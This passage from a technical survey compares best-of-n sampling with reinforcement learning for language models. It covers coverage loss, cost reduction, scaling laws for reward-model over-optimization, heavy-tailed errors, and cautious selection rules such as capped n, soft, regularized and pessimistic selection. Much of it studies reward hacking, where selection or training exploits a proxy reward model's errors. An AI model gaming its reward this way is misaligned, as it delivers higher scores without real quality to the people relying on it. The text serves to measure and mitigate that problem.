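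Reinforcement learning starts from the same coverage as best-of-n, but training changes the model it samples from. Best-of-n always draws from the original model, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out, whereas a model in training may lose the variety in its outputs that it was learning from. Experimenters look for this loss by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

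In several measurements from 2026, training raised first-attempt accuracy but left the share of problems solved within many attempts unchanged or lower. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share solved within 64 attempts fell by about three. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, on 120 problems from an American mathematics competition. The original model solved 68.3% of them within 256 attempts, and the trained one solved 66.8%. A hybrid of the two solved 72.5%, with first-attempt accuracy about one point below the trained model's, so the loss of variety from training is avoidable.

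Training does not affect coverage the same way in every model. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) found that training lowered coverage at 256 attempts from 51.2% to 48.3% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but left it about level, at 64.2% against 63.3%, in a 4-billion-parameter one. More than a fifth of the larger model's original responses ran past the length limit. Training nearly eliminated these overruns, and this alone may explain why the model's coverage did not fall.

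*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked at individual questions, with 1,024 attempts at each. In one comparison, the original model solved 22 questions that the trained model never solved, and the trained model solved 12 that the original never did. Selection may still have been able to find some of those 12 answers with more draws from the original model, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,024 draws. This hardly matters when choosing a method, since an answer that needs 10,000 draws is out of reach at any normal n.

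### Equal KL, different behaviour

Plots of true utility against KL divergence put best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning on the same axis, as if a nat of divergence meant the same thing for both. One objection is that the two methods raise the score differently. Selection only chooses among the original model's responses, so whatever tended to accompany a high score before still does. Training changes the network that writes the responses, and it can raise the score while breaking the link between score and quality.

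A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose scores and true utility are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The table compares best-of-1,000, which has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, with two other changes that have the same KL divergence. One is the exponential tilt, the ideal solution of penalized reinforcement learning, and the other shifts every score upwards but leaves true utility unchanged.

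| Change, at 5.9 nats | Average score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Exponential tilt | 3.44 | 1.72 |
| Shift in score alone | 2.98 | 0 |

All three look successful to someone who sees only the score and the KL divergence. The third has achieved nothing.

The main reply draws on the same table. The ideal tilt also only reweights the original responses, so it preserves the correlation, and here it does slightly better than best-of-n. The KL penalty also discourages the bad shift, which gets a lower score for the same number of nats. On this view, the worry is about training that misses its goal. That may happen, since Choi and colleagues got only about half of the ideal improvement in their small experiment, but a smaller improvement isn't in itself evidence that the correlation broke.

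The dispute then depends on what training changes inside the network. A model might have partly separate processes for getting facts right and for sounding convincing, and training on ratings could strengthen only the second, which filtering cannot do. It is equally plausible that training strengthens both, the second slightly more, and the result would then look much like that of filtering. Nobody can tell which happens from the KL divergence alone.

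Best-of-n appears safe partly because very large pools of samples are impractical. Training can produce responses to which the original model gave a probability of e^−30, and best-of-n would need about 10^13 draws to find one. With a pool that large, best-of-n would also find responses that the reward model happens to score too highly. It is therefore more conservative than training at the pool sizes people use, but that doesn't mean selection is safer than training at equal strength.

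### Cutting the cost

The n attempts can run in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait n times as long, but each one still adds to the computing cost.

Speculative rejection reduces the computation best-of-n needs by stopping weak candidates early. The program starts a large pool of responses, pauses partway through, scores the partial responses and drops the lowest. It repeats this until the remaining responses are complete, then returns the one with the highest score. For example, if it starts 64 responses and drops half of those remaining after each quarter of the length, it generates the equivalent of 30 full responses instead of 64. Short partial responses also use less memory, so the program can start more responses than the hardware could hold at full length.

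The saving depends on a fragment's score predicting the final score. Developers mostly train reward models on complete responses, and a careful answer may start slowly and be eliminated in the first round. Lin and Zhang acknowledge this mismatch for their own method, and rely on earlier evidence that a fragment's score tracks the final score when the fragment is a complete thought. They also tested CARDS, a related method that accepts or rejects one stretch of text at a time. On MMLU-Pro with the larger Llama model, CARDS took 528 minutes and scored 50.3%, while best-of-64 took 1,293 minutes and scored 52.5%.

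The other remedy is to train a model to write what best-of-n would have selected, so that each query needs only one response. Variational best-of-n looks for the model with the smallest KL divergence from the selected distribution. Since selection multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), with u its quantile, this amounts to maximizing

$$(n-1)\times\text{average of }\log u \;-\; \mathrm{KL}$$

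where KL is the divergence from the original model. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with log u in place of the score. To estimate u, the developer draws several responses from the original model and counts how many score lower. The logarithm makes low ranks costly and high ones nearly equal. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 10th gains 2.3, and moving it from the 90th to the top gains only 0.1, so a freakishly high score brings almost no extra reward.

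Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method trains a model on both the best and the worst response in each pool. One part of the training imitates the best responses. The other compares the best with the worst, using the known amount by which best-of-n favours one over the other. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by a factor, and the logarithms of the factors for the best and worst responses differ on average by (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is about 18 for a pool of eight. The training pushes the model towards that gap and no further, whereas a method that only rewards a larger gap has no natural stopping point.

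Training a model to imitate best-of-n saves compute when there are many queries. If training takes as much compute as generating ten million responses, best-of-64 uses less in total for roughly the first 160,000 queries. The imitator may also copy imperfectly, and it is no longer a clean baseline because it requires training.

A developer who plans to keep using best-of-n can instead train the model for it. Nakano and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reinforcement learning might optimize for best-of-n performance, and *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this by rewarding the best response in a group rather than the average one. With groups of eight, this method significantly beat the other training methods on four of five datasets, by up to 3.7 percentage points.

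### Running a fair comparison

An experimenter comparing best-of-n with another steering method has to decide what to hold equal. Someone who wants to deploy a system needs equal computation, counting the reward model's work and, for a trained model, a share of the training. Someone who wants to know how much a given improvement harms the rest of the model's behaviour needs equal KL divergence, with response length and similar side effects reported alongside it. The two comparisons can favour different methods. In WebGPT, best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning with one attempt per question, but neither computation nor KL divergence was held equal.

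The baseline should also be tuned as much as the method it is compared with. The n and temperature should be chosen by true utility on separate prompts, preferably with a plot showing how performance changes with n. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), which steers image generators, plots best-of-n for every budget from 1 to 1,000 samples against the computation used. The size of the sampling model should be tuned too. When Nakano and colleagues looked for the best use of a fixed amount of computation, they chose best-of-4 for their smallest model and best-of-64 for their largest.

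The judge should be different from the reward model used for selection, since best-of-n raises that model's scores even when nothing else improves. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* also scores its images with reward models not used for steering. A second reward model is easy to use, but it may share the first one's mistakes, especially if both learned from similar data. Nakano and colleagues trained theirs on a separate part of the comparisons and found that it predicted human preferences well for best-of-n. They did not extend that claim to answers from reinforcement learning, so comparing the two methods still requires human judges or known correct answers.

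## When more samples make the chosen response worse

Drawing more responses can only raise the winning response's score, but the response's true utility may rise for a while and then fall. This is over-optimization, which many papers call reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. In principle, this is easy to avoid in best-of-n, because a developer who knows how many samples it takes for true utility to peak can stop there.

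### A reward model in place of people

Researchers had often noticed the effect before anyone measured it carefully, because tracing a whole curve takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these by replacing the human with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true utility. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then used best-of-n to select responses by proxy score, and scored the winners with the gold model.

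With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the average gold score rose with n and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected reply | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | a pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
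| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The chosen answer is right at n = 10, but a series of wrong answers replaces it as n grows. Results for single prompts are much noisier than the average, and here the gold score recovers at the end, but only because the gold model mistakenly rates the pothole above the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people's judgments. Gao and colleagues name this second gap as their main limitation.

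### Where the curve turns

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score for best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

on a scale where ordinary responses average 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. They settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. Then they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, as a genuine test of its predictions, and it held up well.

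The square root is a natural choice because, if scores are normally distributed, the winner's score grows roughly in proportion to d. The highest of n scores lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence is close to log n − 1. The coefficient α is the rate at which true utility rises at first, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL divergence is α²/(4β²) and the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper mislabels the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. The table shows the corresponding values of n for invented coefficients with α = 1.

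| β | KL at the peak | n at the peak | Gain at the peak | n where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 nat | 6 | 0.5 | 147 |
| 0.25 | 4 nats | 147 | 1.0 | 24 million |

Halving β doubles the best attainable gain and moves the peak from 6 samples to 147. It also spreads the decline over so many more samples that hardly anyone would draw enough to lose the whole gain.

In the real experiment, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. α also changed smoothly with size, and larger reward models reached higher gold scores overall. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

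A 6-billion-parameter sampling model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better responses, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their law, the attainable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence a developer allows.

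They derive this from a simplified model. There are many possible responses, whose true utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Someone who knows only the results of M comparisons picks a relevant response, and the expected gain over an ordinary draw is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

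The limit from K holds no matter how good the judge is. The original model picks responses without regard to utility, so its picks have average utility. By a standard inequality, a distribution K nats away from the original model can raise average utility by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). For best-of-64, where K is 3.17 nats, the limit is about 2.5 standard deviations.

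M limits the achievable utility because the comparisons cover only some of the possible responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. They give no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields only average utility in expectation. Even someone who knew the exact utility of every compared response could do no better than take the best of roughly 2pM normal draws. The expected maximum of that many draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), which grows very slowly. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the limit rises from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations.

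A developer can come close to the bound by using all the comparisons to compare every pair in a group of about √(2M) responses, which ranks the whole group. Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking responses by the share of comparisons they win has the same effect in the limit.

The practical advice is to increase K in step with log M. In the simplified model, making K too large brings no benefit but does no harm, because the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. A trained reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike those in its data and can be badly wrong about them, so in practice true utility can fall instead of levelling off.

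Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy design at a larger scale. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gain in gold score at any n.

With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) explained 98.9% and 97.2%. When the team added realistic noise that flipped about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95% or 96%.

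The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than it looks from these figures. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and did very slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the two functions are hard to tell apart over such a short range. For the larger proxies, √(log M) did fit better by a statistically significant margin. It is safer to conclude that each further gain requires multiplying the amount of data, which is true under either formula.

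### Only the top of the ranking counts

These laws describe the curve without explaining why true utility should ever fall. The explanation starts from a function Q(u), the average true utility of responses at score quantile u. Averaging it over the winner's quantile, with the density n·u^(n−1) derived earlier, gives the true utility of best-of-n:

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this known identity to work out when V can decline. An extra draw changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The probability that the winner of n draws lies below quantile u while the next draw lies above it is u^n(1 − u). The extra draw is therefore worth

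$$V(n+1)-V(n) = \int_0^1 u^{n}(1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

where dQ is the change in Q over each small step up the ranking. The weight u^n(1 − u) is never negative. If Q rises all the way, every extra draw helps, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which means that the value of a 65th draw depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 98.5th percentile. At n = 64, half of all winners come from above roughly the 99th percentile.

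A small fault in the ranking can do a lot of damage. Suppose 30% of responses in the bottom half are correct, 70% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and only 20% of those in the top 1%.

| n | 1 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selected responses that are correct | 49.5% | 66.4% | 62.6% | 46.3% | 23.8% |

With this reward model, best-of-64 is worse than picking a response at random, but the fault in the top 1% lowers the average over all responses by only half a percentage point. Benchmarks for reward models usually average over the whole ranking, so a model like this one could do well on them.

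Gui, Shao and colleagues also prove that V never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same, and a developer can stop at the first n where another draw brings no improvement. But a curve that rises up to n = 32 may still fall by n = 1,000, because a fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses has almost no effect until n approaches 1,000.

### Which errors make utility fall

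Whether Q starts to fall as n grows depends on the errors in the score. The simplest assumption is that the score equals true utility plus an error unrelated to it. A very high score can then come from a good response or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases.

Suppose half of all responses are right, with utility 1, and half are wrong, with utility 0. A response that scores s is either right with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. If p is the density of the errors, the odds that it is right are p(s − 1) to p(s). The table gives the resulting probabilities for Gaussian (normal) errors with standard deviation 1, Laplace errors with scale 1, and heavy-tailed Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom.

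| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 73% | 52% |

The Gaussian density falls by a larger factor with each extra point of error, so a higher score is always stronger evidence of a right answer. The Laplace density falls by the same factor with each point, so the evidence stops getting stronger. The heavy-tailed density falls by a smaller and smaller factor, until an error of 50 is nearly as likely as one of 49 and the score gives hardly any information about which responses are right.

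Best-of-n follows the same patterns. With Gaussian errors it keeps improving, but very slowly, because even a large increase in n barely raises the top score. With Laplace errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average of a random draw. For the heavy-tailed errors in the table, the best n is 11, by exact calculation. The size of the errors mostly affects how much selection gains at the peak and has little effect on where the peak is.

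A better reward model can delay the drop in utility and make it smaller. In simulations with even heavier tails, raising the correlation between score and utility from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in utility from n = 12 to n = 32. It also reduced the loss between the peak and n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of utility.

Gao and colleagues had already seen that ordinary noise could not produce their curves, because expected utility rises linearly with the score when utility and error are independent and both normal. They suspected that selection was reaching responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may learn to favour length even where extra length no longer helps. Such errors depend on the response, so the assumption that error and utility are independent fails.

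Once errors can depend on utility, even Gaussian errors can cause a decline. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider right answers whose scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers with a lower mean μ_w but a larger spread σ_w. Best-of-n succeeds when the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. With a small pool the means mostly decide this, and right answers win more often. With a large pool the spreads decide it. Each group's maximum grows like its mean plus its spread times √(2 log n), and setting the two equal gives

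$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. The formula only roughly estimates the n at which wrong answers catch up, and Yano and colleagues caution that it doesn't give the exact best n. When n is well above n*, accuracy falls to zero, which is worse than the return to the average under independent heavy-tailed errors.

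More samples can make the chosen response worse even when the reward model's overall accuracy is high. In one of Gui, Shao and colleagues' simulations, where errors were larger for worse responses, the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83%, but true utility fell once n passed 32.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

An earlier version of the heavy-tail result also covers reinforcement learning. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true utility plus error and ask what happens under very strong optimization. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They call an outcome catastrophic if the score grows without limit but true utility ends up no higher than it would be without optimization.

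Their theorems closest to best-of-n concern a simpler procedure, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold and raises it. Suppose the errors are independent of utility. If their tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than utility's, the average utility of the kept responses approaches the average for all responses as the threshold rises. If the errors' tail is lighter than every exponential and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the kept responses grows without limit.

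The problem is worse for reinforcement learning. A trained model could behave almost exactly like the original but very occasionally produce a response with an enormous score. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this can make the average score arbitrarily high while the KL divergence from the original stays close to zero, so a KL penalty would not prevent it. This cannot happen with best-of-n, because it increases the probability of any response by at most a factor of n.

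Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling-7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence was only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would practically never write it. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they aren't evidence that the errors are independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice the errors do depend on it.

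### How often it happens

Gui, Shao and colleagues looked for declines in a public collection of responses to five kinds of task: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice knowledge questions, Python programming and following exact instructions. Each prompt had 32 responses from one of four language models, each marked correct or incorrect. Thirteen learned reward models scored the responses, giving 65 pairs of task and reward model.

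For each pair, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses with the share among all 32. The top four had a lower share in only six pairs, all in programming.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Correctness lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
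| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |

Only Eurus-7B shows a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The last four reward models in the table make the chosen response worse from the second sample onwards because they rank wrong programs above right ones more often than not. This decline has little to do with sampling too much. Nemotron-340B was the largest of the thirteen, so size alone does not prevent this problem.

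Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from the reward model Starling-7B were roughly normal. They tested it on general chat text, not code, so the results don't conflict, but together they show that a harmless-looking score distribution is little reassurance. Gui, Shao and colleagues tried to predict the failures from the spread of the top scores alone and did worse than chance.

The wrong programs that the reward models ranked highest were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include an explanation, but they contained fewer examples and tests. These correlations don't establish which features raised the reward models' scores.

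The sampling model also mattered. Eurus-7B lost 17.8 points between its best n and n = 32 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, but only 1.1 on programs by Llama 3 8B. Gao and colleagues found that the peak hardly moves with the size of the sampling model, but this evidently doesn't extend to models from different developers.

A second experiment used one model to generate up to n = 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level word problems (GSM8K). When four reward models scored each answer together with its question, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as n increased. When the team withheld the question, the best n on MATH-500 for one of the four, Tulu-3 8B, dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256.

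An unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the failure. In the failing version, the team presented the answer without its question, as if the user had written it. In a control experiment, they kept the usual chat format and put a placeholder where the question had been. The best n was then 96, and the decline after it was not significant.

Other work has found declines outside programming. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a pessimistic selection rule, reports that accuracy under standard best-of-n rises and then falls on GSM8K, where Gui, Shao and colleagues found no clear decline. Lin and Zhang also saw a decline on MMLU-Pro. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that as the pool grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too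 high.

So the failures probably aren't specific to code. They depend on the combination of task, sampling model and reward model, and on how many samples the experimenter draws. A pool of 32 is only 2.5 nats, while Gao and colleagues went to 10. Many of the 59 pairs without a bad top might also decline in larger pools.

### Setting a cap on n

Gui, Shao and colleagues turned their test into a rule for choosing n. They split the prompts for each pair into two halves. On the first half, they checked whether the top four responses were correct less often than the whole pool. If so, they chose the n between 1 and 32 that gave the highest accuracy on that half; otherwise, they kept n = 32. They tested the chosen n on the second half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that n was never tested on the prompts used to choose it.

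On the six bad pairs, the cap improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. The average improvement over all 65 pairs was 0.85 points because most pairs needed no cap. A softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-ranking responses, somewhat like HedgeTune, gained about the same on the bad pairs. For four of the bad pairs, the best n over all prompts was 1, which means not using the reward model.

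Ordinary ranking accuracy would have identified the risky pairs about as well. A cap clearly helped in nine of the 130 halves. The test on the top four rated a randomly chosen one of these nine as riskier than a randomly chosen one of the others 98.3% of the time. Ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference was not significant. In this collection, the reward models that ranked the top responses badly also ranked responses poorly in general. The test on the top responses would have a clearer advantage with a reward model that is accurate overall and wrong only about the top responses, as in the simulations.

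Tuning the cap requires responses whose true utility is known, which are easy to get for programs and mathematics but harder for open-ended writing. The cap also protects only against failures that the chosen measure of utility covers. For example, a cap tuned for correctness would not protect against a reward model that favours correct answers in a style the user had asked to avoid.

Yano and colleagues propose a version that needs no labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores in a pool and treats the group with the higher mean as the right answers. It stops sampling early if the formula for n* predicts that wrong answers will overtake them. This can work when right answers score higher on average. On the programming task, where Starling-7B usually ranked wrong programs above right ones, the method would probably swap the two groups.

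## Selection rules that trust the top score less

A cap on n limits over-optimization by keeping the pool small. Other methods keep a large pool but change the selection rule so that the highest-scoring response isn't always chosen. Most need extra information, such as a measure of how unusual a response is, a second reward model, or a set of responses with known true utility.

### Soft and regularized selection

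Soft best-of-n picks a response from the pool at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). This temperature is separate from the one used to generate the responses. A value close to zero gives plain best-of-n, and a very high value makes every response in the pool equally likely.

Regularized best-of-n, which Jinnai and colleagues proposed in 2024, has no random step. It returns the response with the highest value of

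$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \text{average distance from typical responses}$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The distance compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means, and the rest of the pool can serve as the sample of typical responses.

The four egg replies show how the rules differ. Suppose A and B, which give the same time, are a distance of 0.2 apart, C is 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B, and D is 0.8 from A and 1.0 from both B and C.

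| Reply | Score | Plain | Soft, temperature 1 | Average distance | Score with penalty, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the bare figure | 0.4 | 0% | 8% | 0.60 | −1.4 |
| B: the figure with advice | 1.9 | 0% | 36% | 0.60 | **0.1** |
| C: the cheerful six minutes | 2.3 | 100% | 54% | 0.80 | −0.1 |
| D: "It depends." | −0.8 | 0% | 2% | 0.93 | −3.6 |

Plain selection returns C, which is wrong. Soft selection returns a correct reply 44% of the time, and no temperature raises that above about 51%, because the rule uses only the scores and C has the highest. Regularized selection returns B once λ exceeds 2. It succeeds because it penalizes unusual replies, and the wrong reply happens to be unusual. If six minutes were the sampling model's usual answer, the same penalty would favour the wrong reply.

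Measuring the distance between every pair of responses takes 2,016 comparisons for a pool of 64 and 523,776 for a pool of 1,024. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports that Jinnai and colleagues' method improved on plain best-of-n as the pool grew, but calls it impractical for large pools because it needs so many comparisons.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Each of these rules has a setting that someone must choose. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to choose it. HedgeTune needs a set of responses with both a score and a true utility, which can come from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge. It converts the scores to quantiles and looks for the setting at which stronger selection stops helping. For plain best-of-n, this means setting the derivative of V(n), the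 true utility of best-of-n, to zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

As before, Q(u) is the average true utility at quantile u. For Soft best-of-n, the condition means that among the responses the rule would return, a higher rank no longer goes with higher true utility.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true utility has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which would leave HedgeTune only one solution to find. The theorem fails for some reward models. Suppose responses are right only between the 50th and 99th percentiles of reward score and above the 99.99th. Best-of-n then picks a right response 93% of the time at n = 6, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. HedgeTune could settle on the wrong turning point with such a reward model, though few people would draw enough responses for the last rise to matter.

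They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which runs plain best-of-n with a random pool size. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that the pool is never empty, and uses the result as n. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over these pool sizes gives the density

$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

which is very close to an exponential tilt by quantile. At the same average quantile, its KL divergence exceeds the tilt's by at most 0.007 nats. The practical gain over plain best-of-n is small, since that method's win rate is already within a percentage point of the optimum. Best-of-Poisson is mainly useful as a continuous dial, and it still declines at high settings when the top of the ranking is bad.

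In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and true utility among the top 5%. When n was about 50 or more, Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature had about 10% higher true utility than plain best-of-n. They then trained small reward models on a larger model's judgements, as Gao and colleagues had done, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where over-optimization caused true utility to peak and then fall, tuned soft selection reached the peak and avoided the decline. The best setting was to ignore the scores when higher scores meant lower true utility throughout.

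*From Curiosity to Caution* describes the improvement over standard best-of-n as limited, probably because the KL divergence of best-of-n is already small at realistic n. A developer who has the labels that HedgeTune needs could also use them to choose n and get much of the benefit.

### Linear weights

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism that separates the strength of selection from the pool size. It multiplies each response's ordinary probability by

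$$\max\left\{\frac{\text{score}-c}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

where β sets the strength and the program finds the cutoff c that makes the multipliers average 1. Responses below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.

In the egg pool with β = 1, the cutoff is 0.2 and the multipliers for C, B and A are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.2. The rule returns C 52.5% of the time, B 42.5% and A 5%, and never returns D. With β = 0.1 or less, it always returns C.

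The formula maximizes the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the multipliers and 1. Squaring the difference heavily penalizes very large multipliers. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no multiplier can exceed 11, while an exponential tilt with the same β can multiply a rare response's probability by about 22,000. The limit protects against responses that the sampling model rarely produces and the reward model badly overrates.

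To draw from this distribution, the program goes through the sampled responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one accepted. This procedure needs no labels, but choosing a good β requires them. Once the pool is large enough for the given β, a theoretical lower bound on performance holds no matter how many more responses the program draws.

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with plain best-of-8,192, sampling from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single response.

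| Reward model | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, plain | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, plain | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The clearest gain is with OASST on GSM8K, where plain selection made the answers worse than a single draw. Many of the other differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for plain selection.

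### Adjusting to each prompt

A single β applies the same caution to every prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, instead vary the rule according to the top scores in each pool. With scores s scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each response gets the weight

$$\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{s}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where λ now acts as a temperature. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of Soft best-of-n. At α = 2 it rises linearly with the score.

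The value of α depends on how crowded the scores are near the maximum. For each of the K highest scores, the program divides the (K+1)th score's distance from 1 by that score's distance from 1. It then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios to get κ. If the top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 and the fourth is 0.90, κ is 1.54. If the top three are 0.91, 0.905 and 0.902 and the fourth is still 0.90, κ is 0.06. Then α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the value of κ at which α is 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2. With κ₀ = 0.1, the two examples give α = 1.94 and α = 1.37.

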